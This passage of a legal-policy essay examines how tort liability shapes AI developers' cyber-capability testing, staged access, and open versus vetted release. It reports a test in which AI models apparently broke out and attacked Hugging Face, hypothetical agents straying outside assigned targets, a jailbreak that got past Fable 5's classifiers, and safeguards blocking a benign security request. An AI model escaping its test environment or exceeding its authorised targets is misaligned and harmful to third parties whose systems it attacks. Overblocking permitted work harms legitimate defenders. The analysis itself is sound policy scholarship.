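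The developer skips the test, even though testing would reduce the total cost to society from $50 million to $17 million. If the report did not affect what victims could collect, the developer would expect to pay only $9 million after testing, so it would test.

A test report that records a danger creates legal risk for the developer mainly when the developer can't remove the danger completely. Developers usually can't do so with hacking ability, because safeguards tend to reduce the danger without removing it.

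Wendy Wagner's argument is weaker for released models than for chemicals. A study of whether a chemical causes cancer took six to eight years, and the manufacturer often kept the composition secret. An expert with access to a model can find out much faster whether it writes exploits, so a developer that chose not to test can't count on the victim being unable to show what the model does. Victims are more likely to have trouble proving that the attacker used this model, and the developer's failure to test doesn't make that harder. The argument is stronger for models that a developer uses only internally or has withdrawn, because outsiders may never be able to test them.

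Recent lawsuits against OpenAI also suggest that too little testing can be as damaging in court as an incriminating report. In *Raine*, the family alleges that the company cut months of planned safety evaluation to one week so that it could launch a model a day before Google's Gemini. The claims over the Hugging Face incident rely instead on what OpenAI had learned. California, for example, alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

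A developer can't easily get rid of records it already has. In a letter published by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI on 3 August to preserve its evaluation records, including those about earlier intrusions and any staff complaints or recommendations about safeguards. They warned of court sanctions if it did not. Alabama followed with a subpoena later that month, according to *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026). A manager reading these demands might decide to put fewer concerns in writing. In *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, litigation consultant Jorge Monroy instead urges companies to document their risk controls, because jurors may treat unexpected behaviour by an AI system as evidence of inadequate safeguards.

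### Evidence from other industries

Chemicals are the most worrying precedent. In 1997 Wendy Wagner reported that no toxicity research was available for more than 80% of the chemicals in commerce. A federal committee responsible for choosing chemicals to test had no information on people's exposure to more than 1,700 of the 2,226 it had identified. Wagner also cited tobacco, asbestos, the drug DES and the Dalkon Shield contraceptive as disasters that followed when the law did too little to make companies check long-term safety.

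These figures show that companies did little testing, but not how much liability discouraged it. Wendy Wagner also blames markets and regulators. Buyers rarely reward a manufacturer for studying a disease that may appear decades later, so many companies would probably have skipped the research even if no one could sue them.

Evidence from cars and medical devices is more encouraging. Ramakrishnan cites research by Conor Dwyer Reynolds which found that private lawyers helped start car recalls by investigating defects. George Horvath, who studied lawsuits over medical devices, argues that product liability can give manufacturers a reason to produce and disclose information about risk. But he finds that courts are making this less likely by how they interpret comment k, a provision of the Second Restatement that shields some products from liability.

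Cars are probably the better comparison for hacking, because the harm appears quickly and investigators can examine the product afterwards. But a regulator can also order car recalls, so the car makers' record is not evidence that lawsuits alone would be enough.

### Making the tests themselves safe

Testing can also cause the harm it is meant to prevent, as it did at Hugging Face. A rule that encouraged more tests without making them safer could therefore lead to more break-ins.

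Suppose that in the original example, a poorly isolated test has a 5% chance of causing a break-in that costs outsiders $40 million. The expected harm is $2 million, and better isolation would prevent the break-in for $1 million. A developer liable for the break-in would therefore pay for the isolation under either strict liability or negligence. Without liability, the developer saves the $1 million and leaves the risk to others.

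Isolation raises the expected cost of testing from $7 million to $8 million, still far below the $50 million of harm that an untested release would cause. But a developer that expects to pay for only 15% of that harm, or $7.5 million, would now skip the test. If victims can easily trace a break-in to a developer's test but not an attack to its released model, liability could make testing more expensive for the developer than releasing the model untested. Exempting tests from liability would be a poor solution, because outsiders would then pay for the harm from careless tests. It would be better to make developers pay for more of the harm that follows an untested release.

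The attorneys general also demanded that OpenAI stop testing whether its models could carry out advanced attacks until it showed that it could run the tests responsibly. That makes sense for a test environment that has already failed. But if OpenAI kept releasing new models during the pause, it would know less about what they could do. A demand to pause the tests should therefore also cover the release of any model that still needs them.

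The letter cites a Reuters report that OpenAI often runs several evaluations at once and that employees sometimes struggle to keep up with the data. Safe testing therefore requires both better isolation and enough people to watch the tests.

### Penalties for failing to investigate

Ramakrishnan suggests several ways legislators could discourage developers from staying ignorant of problems with their models. A developer that loses a lawsuit could owe extra damages if it had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the incident, or had not hired competent independent evaluators. After a catastrophe, directors and senior managers could be personally liable if the company had not used such evaluators.

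Extra damages would help in some of the cases above. If a developer expects to pay for 10% of the harm, its expected bill for an untested release is $5 million, so it doesn't test. If courts doubled the damages for untested models, the bill would rise to $10 million and the developer would test. But the penalty applies only after a successful lawsuit, so it doesn't help when victims cannot identify the model. It also has no effect on the developer with only $60 million to lose. Making managers personally liable might affect that developer, because they may want to protect their own money even when the company has nothing left to lose.

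Another approach would make it easier to prove causation against companies that had not done adequate research. Berger and Wendy Wagner both proposed similar changes for toxic products. In the test report example, suppose victims could collect all their losses from a developer that had not tested, as they could from one with an incriminating report. The developer would then expect to pay $50 million if it did not test, compared with $17 million if it did. This would remove the advantage of ignorance without taking evidence away from victims. But the rule should apply only to harms that a reasonable test could have revealed, or developers would be paying for dangers they could not have found.

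### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil proposes a different use of punitive damages. Some disasters would cause more harm than any company or insurer could pay for, so the threat of a lawsuit cannot fully deter companies from risking them. He would have courts add the expected cost of such disasters to the damages in smaller cases that arise from similar risks.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a careless testing practice has a 1 in 20 chance of causing a minor break-in and a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $100 billion disaster. The expected loss from the disaster is $10 million. To make the developer take that loss into account, a court would have to add $200 million to the damages for each minor break-in, since a 1 in 20 chance of paying $200 million also has an expected cost of $10 million.

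American law would not currently allow Weil's award. Punitive damages usually require malice or recklessness, and courts do not base them on disasters that never happened. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court also held that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. If the minor break-in cost its victim $1 million, the award would be 200 times the compensation. The award would also depend on the probability of the disaster, which experts would disagree about widely.

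Large penalties for near misses could also discourage developers from looking for them. Anthropic, for example, found its incidents by searching its own records. If each discovery could cost $200 million, a developer would have a strong reason not to search. Courts could reduce this problem by imposing much smaller penalties when a developer promptly reported an incident and fixed the cause.

Using an economic model of liability for AI products, Chen et al. find that making companies pay damages that exceed the actual harm in ordinary cases can benefit society by discouraging them from giving AI systems too much autonomy. For extreme risks, however, they find that regulation can work better than liability.

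### Protecting test records

Legislators could instead stop claimants from using test reports in court. In the test report example, the developer would then test, because the report would not increase what victims could collect. Even without this evidence, victims as a group would be better off. Their expected losses after compensation would fall from $40 million to $8 million, because most of the harm would never happen.

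The protection helps only if the developer would not have tested without it. If the developer would have tested anyway, the protection only makes it harder for victims to prove their claims. It would also protect a developer that found a serious danger and released the model without addressing it, which is the conduct that punitive damages are supposed to punish.

A narrower rule would work better. It could exempt a developer from punitive damages, but not from paying compensation, if the developer had commissioned a competent test, acted on the results and reported any serious danger to a regulator. This kind of conditional protection is called a safe harbour, one of six policy tools the panel discussed in RAND's *Tort Liability and Governance for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

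### Testing duties set by statute

A statute can require tests even if no one sues. Ramakrishnan argued in 2024 that tort law was the best way to regulate AI, and that direct regulation might be premature because highly dangerous abilities had not yet emerged. He now writes that these abilities are emerging, and that developers must have a legal duty to investigate and reduce the risks, with independent experts or officials checking their work.

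California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act partly address the problem. Ramakrishnan explains that both require developers of the most advanced models to disclose their precautions against dangerous misuse. They also cover harm that a model causes without meaningful human oversight, and California's law specifically mentions cyberattacks of this kind.

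These laws are mainly about transparency. California requires large developers to publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risks and to follow it, but does not prescribe particular tests. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The Hugging Face intrusion caused far less harm than that, and so would most attacks on a single hospital. A developer could therefore comply fully without testing for the most likely kind of break-in.

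The penalties may also be too small. In the original example, a developer that expects to pay for 5% of the harm has an expected cost of $2.5 million if it doesn't test and $7 million if it does. Even a fine that was certain to be imposed would have to exceed $4.5 million to change its decision. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. The EU's AI Act, which does require adversarial testing of the most capable models, allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

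Unlike the threat of damages, a statutory duty to test can influence a developer that could never pay for a disaster, because a regulator can enforce it before anyone is hurt. It also makes keeping records less risky, because a developer that must test anyway can't protect itself by staying ignorant. But a developer could satisfy a badly written statute with a superficial test that it expects the model to pass. Liability is still useful because a court can ask after an attack whether the test was good enough for that model.

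## Whether liability encourages staged access

A developer whose tests show that a model is dangerous can stage access to it. The developer first gives the model only to vetted users, or gives the public a version with some abilities withheld, and widens access later. Liability encourages this if a general release would cost the developer more in damages than a staged one. It can also discourage staged access, because a developer that keeps track of its users collects evidence that victims can use against it.

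### What developers have done

Staged access is older than cyber-capable models. In February 2019, OpenAI published the smallest version of its text model GPT-2 and held back the larger ones for fear of misuse, as Ramakrishnan notes.

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. The company gave Claude Mythos Preview to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reports that the programme had about 200 partners in more than 15 countries by early June.

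On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public with its hacking skills blocked. It has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Glasswing partners received without the cyber safeguards. In Fable 5, classifiers divert requests that look like cyber work to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user gets a notice. Anthropic reported that fewer than 5% of sessions involved any diversion, counting diversions for biology and chemistry. The versions released in November follow the same pattern, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

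In August Anthropic added indirect access to Mythos 5 through some security products, which run the model in the background and show the customer only a finished result, such as a suggested repair. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the risk is highest when a user can steer the model.

Security workers who need direct access can apply for one of three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes as of October:

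| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming suspected flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, exploit development | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

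OpenAI began a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February. In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced an expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. The highest tiers get GPT-5.4-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse fewer security requests. The contract for business customers limits access to the customer's own staff, and to defensive and authorised work. OpenAI can suspend a customer at its sole discretion.

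### The reasons they gave

Anthropic presented Glasswing as a head start for defenders. In its April announcement, quoted in Willison (2026), it predicted that such abilities would soon spread, perhaps to people not committed to using them safely. In June it said it had waited for safeguards strong enough for a general release.

OpenAI put more weight on who the user is, because defenders and attackers often make the same requests. It also argued that it learns about a model's risks by deploying the model carefully, and that it was neither practical nor appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

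None of the companies gave liability as a reason in these announcements. That is weak evidence about their motives, because a company worried about lawsuits would be unlikely to say so in a product launch. Restricted access can also be good business. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, notes that OpenAI brought Hugging Face into its trusted access programme after the July intrusion, which made Hugging Face a customer for the models that had attacked it.

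Under an indemnity in OpenAI's contract, a business customer must reimburse OpenAI for any damages it has to pay a third party because someone used the customer's access in breach of the programme's terms. The usual limits on the customer's liability don't apply. The indemnity doesn't stop a victim from suing OpenAI, but it moves some of the cost to the customer. A customer might have to pay even if a thief had stolen its login details, because the contract makes it responsible for everything done with them.

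An indemnity is worth only as much as the customer can pay, so it gives OpenAI a financial reason to prefer a bank to a two-person security firm, even if both are equally careful.

### Government pressure in 2026

President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and cyber security on 2 June. It told agencies to design a voluntary scheme under which developers would give the government access to the most cyber-capable models for 30 days before wider release. DLA Piper (2026) notes that the government and developers would also choose trusted partners for early access together, and that the order created no mandatory licence. A&O Shearman credits Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber with reshaping the administration's approach to AI.

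Ten days later the government used a much stronger power. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. The company switched off both models for everyone because it saw no other way to be sure of complying. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the directive. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the directive the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

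Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of tricking the model past its safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described the method as essentially asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The method had revealed a few minor, already known flaws, which Anthropic said other public models could also find. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a fair and transparent process set by statute.

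*GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that on 26 June the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to roughly 100 companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 returned a few days later with a new classifier that blocked the reported jailbreak in over 99% of cases (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*).

Also on 26 June, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol to only about 20 government-approved organisations. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI states that the government had asked for the limited launch, and objects that such a process keeps the best tools from cyber defenders and others who need them. The administration cleared a wide release in early July, after a Commerce Department centre tested the model, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

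This pressure explains the restrictions of June and July much better than liability does, because it worked within hours or weeks, while a tort claim can take years to reach judgment. But it doesn't explain Glasswing, which began two months before the order.

Government clearance would not protect OpenAI from a later claim. Van der Merwe and colleagues write that courts usually treat compliance with regulations as necessary but not sufficient, unless the legislature has decided otherwise. Clearance under a voluntary scheme should count for less, though a jury might still see it as a sign of care.

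### Alternative design or release decision

A victim suing a developer that sells a similar model to everyone without filters could present Fable 5 as a feasible alternative design, and cite the 5% figure to argue that the filters place little burden on ordinary users. The developer could reply that most sessions have nothing to do with security, so the average understates the burden on people who do security work. GPT-5.4-Cyber is even easier to treat as a separate design, because OpenAI changed the model itself through further training.

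The same comparison is less useful against Anthropic if someone misuses Mythos 5. A victim could argue that Fable 5's filters would have stopped the attack. But those filters would also have blocked the work for which Anthropic supplies Mythos 5, so Anthropic could call Fable 5 a different product. The victim would have a stronger argument if they proposed a safeguard that would still let verified defenders do that work, such as a check that defenders own the system they are testing.

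Developers sometimes approve the wrong customer. Identity checks can be part of a design when the software enforces them, but choosing a particular customer is a release decision. Ramakrishnan thinks a design claim would be hard to sustain if a model was very useful, nobody could make it safe against misuse, and the developer gave it to someone evidently unfit to have it.

The victim would then have to rely on negligence, and probably on the rule against negligent entrustment. Under that rule, a person who lends a car to an obviously drunk driver can be liable for the crash. Anthropic vets organisations that want Red Team Access by asking them to confirm that they run background checks and to supply evidence such as accreditations or past test reports. Asking for this is evidence of care, but if the answers contained a warning sign, the victim could argue that Anthropic should have noticed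 it.

A developer's description of the public version also matters. Anthropic announced Fable 5 as a model "that we've made safe for general use", but warned that preventing every universal jailbreak (one that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities) is probably impossible. Under a consumer expectations test, a victim would rely on the claim that the model was safe, and Anthropic would respond that it had warned about jailbreaks.

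### Whether the first stage is a distribution

Most of Glasswing probably counts as distribution under American product law. The free credits are one reason, and another is that Anthropic set a price for Mythos Preview of $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Partners that pay for a model and use it to protect their own systems look like customers, even if there are only 200 of them. A developer therefore can't avoid product liability just by calling a release a preview.

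In Europe, a preview could also affect which directive applies. Suppose a developer gives European partners a hosted model in November 2026 and opens it to everyone in January 2027. The developer could argue that the model reached the market in November, so the 1985 directive still governs it. EU product rules generally apply according to when each item reached the market, not when the product line did, so a copy downloaded in January would fall under the new directive. It is unclear what counts as a separate item when all customers use the same hosted model.

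### What the first stage teaches

The first stage can reveal faults that make a careless second stage hard to defend. Suppose (the figures are invented) that vetted companies run 20,000 tasks and the developer finds that its agents strayed outside their assigned targets in 40 of them. If the public then runs ten million tasks a month, the developer should expect about 20,000 such failures monthly at the same rate. It could not plausibly call the first serious break-in unforeseeable. It might also have to pay punitive damages in a state that allows them for recklessness.

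Staged-access trials also produce evidence that helps developers. OpenAI designed its GPT-5.6 preview partly to find out whether the safeguards interfered with legitimate work. A court applying the risk-utility test needs that information to estimate how much a stricter filter would hinder defenders. If the trial showed that a proposed filter blocked half of all urgent repairs, the developer would have a much stronger response to the claim that it should have used the filter than a general complaint about inconvenience.

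A first stage without incidents is poor evidence that a model is safe for everyone, because vetted users are the least likely to misuse it. That stage may reveal accidents and false alarms, but the developer has to look for misuse in other ways. Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for jailbreaks. They found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Within three days of the launch, the government became concerned about a narrower jailbreak.

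Developers often add safeguards between stages, and evidence law gives them some protection when they do. If a model injures someone and the developer then adds a filter, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence stops the victim from using the filter to prove that the earlier version was defective. The victim can still use it to prove that a filter was feasible, if the developer disputes that. California gives manufacturers less protection, because its Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that the state's version of the rule doesn't apply to strict liability claims.

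Rule 407 covers only measures taken after the injury. It would not protect a developer that used a filter in the first stage and dropped it for the second, because the filter existed before anyone was hurt.

### How traceability can favour open release

Ramakrishnan warns that the rules on causation can reward developers for choosing the riskier open-weight release, because attacks with an open-weight model are harder to trace. The following example uses invented figures to show how large this effect could be.

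A developer can release a model openly by publishing its parameters, or offer it only to vetted users on its own servers. In a hypothetical case, open release would cause $200 million of harm, of which victims could trace 5% to the model. Vetted release would cause $40 million of harm, of which they could trace 80%. If the developer had to pay for all traceable harm, it would pay $10 million after an open release and $32 million after a vetted one. Vetted release would therefore cost the developer $22 million more in liability, even though it would cause $160 million less harm.

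The result can reverse if courts also ask whether the release was defective. The table multiplies the traceable harm by the share of cases in which a court finds a defect.

| How often courts find a defect | Cost of vetted release | Cost of open release | Cheaper for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always, for both | $32 million | $10 million | Open |
| Vetted one time in five, open always | $6.4 million | $10 million | Vetted |
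| Vetted one time in five, open half the time | $6.4 million | $5 million | Open |
| One time in five, for both | $6.4 million | $2 million | Open |

If courts always found the open release defective, the vetted release would be cheaper as long as courts found it defective less than about 31% of the time. If courts found the vetted release defective 20% of the time, it would be cheaper only if they found the open release defective more than 64% of the time.

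Design defect law is unlikely to reach 64%, because claims over open-weight models rarely succeed. It would push the developer towards open release on the figures in the last row. Negligence could encourage staged access more, as Ramakrishnan argues, because a developer that picks the riskier release without a good reason is more likely to lose in court. Under pure strict liability, as in the first row, that choice does not make the developer more likely to lose.

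Better tracing of open-weight attacks would also encourage staged access. In the first row, the two releases cost the same once victims can trace 16% of the harm from an open release. But a developer could also make the vetted release cost less than the open one by keeping fewer records of hosted use. If victims could trace only 20% of the harm from the vetted release, it would cost the developer $8 million in the first row.

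Anthropic's company policy already requires 30 days of data retention for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after which it deletes the data in almost all cases. The records help it detect attacks, but the logs may be gone if a victim takes two months to discover a break-in. Some organisations are exempt and can use Anthropic's verification programme without any data retention. A developer must preserve relevant evidence once it expects a lawsuit, but it can't recover logs it has already deleted.

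The decision also depends on profits, not just damages. A developer that earns $100 million more from a hosted model than from an open one would choose hosting in every row of the table. Liability matters most when hosting and open release are about equally profitable, or when the developer publishes models to help another part of its business.

### Defenders who have to wait

Safeguards and vetting both keep some legitimate users from getting help. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (April 2026) described asking Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to look for interesting patterns in the new settings of Git, a common tool for tracking changes to code. The safeguards blocked the request as a possible violation of Anthropic's usage policy.

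Independent researchers can apply for Anthropic's Defense Access and use it to confirm a suspected flaw, but exploit development requires Red Team Access, which is open only to organisations. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar credential must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two testers with security certifications, and show recent work. These requirements are a sensible way to keep out criminals using new shell companies, but they also exclude honest firms in their first year.

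Large companies have an advantage even when the rules are the same for everyone. An established bank can use its annual report to prove that it has a security programme, and it can more easily accept an uncapped indemnity. Glasswing's launch partners included CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, while smaller competitors outside the programme had to wait for access. Anthropic has tried to reduce the gap with its security products and a fund that will give $35 million in credits to organisations that secure open-source software, but neither lets outsiders send their own prompts to Mythos 5.

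Tort law does little to correct overly strict limits on access. If a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital, the hospital may be able to sue the developer. But if the hospital suffers an attack because the developer refused it a defensive tool, it almost certainly has no claim, since businesses generally have no duty to help strangers. The developer loses only the sale, which is usually worth much less than the protection would have been worth to the hospital. Liability can therefore make a developer too cautious about whom it approves, even while the difficulty of tracing attacks to a model makes an open-weight developer too careless.

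### When open-weight models catch up

The best open-weight models are some months behind the strongest hosted ones, so the benefits of vetting are partly temporary. Suppose the vetted release in the example prevents $160 million of harm a year, spread evenly over the year. If someone else publishes an equally capable open-weight model after six months, and attackers switch to it, vetting prevents only $80 million in the first year and almost nothing after that. But defenders bear the burden of vetting until the developer relaxes its rules.

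A head start of a few months can still be valuable if defenders use it to repair software before attackers get similar tools. But a repair protects only the organisations that install it. None of the weaknesses under attack in Britain this autumn was new, which suggests that many organisations would waste the head start. The benefit is more reliable for services such as cloud platforms, where the provider can install a repair for all its customers.

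A claimant should therefore identify the period in which restricting access would have mattered. A developer might have had no good reason to give everyone exploit-writing tools in April, but by December the same tools might add little to what attackers could already download. The developer would have to show that those alternatives were comparable, since an older open-weight model may handle simple attacks but fail at the one that injured the claimant.

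Open-weight developers could also stage access by hosting a model for defenders for three months before publishing its parameters. This would avoid the objection that a hosted model is a different product from a downloadable one, because the public would eventually get the same download. But a delay doesn't change the model's design, so a claimant who argues that the developer should have waited would have to sue for negligence.
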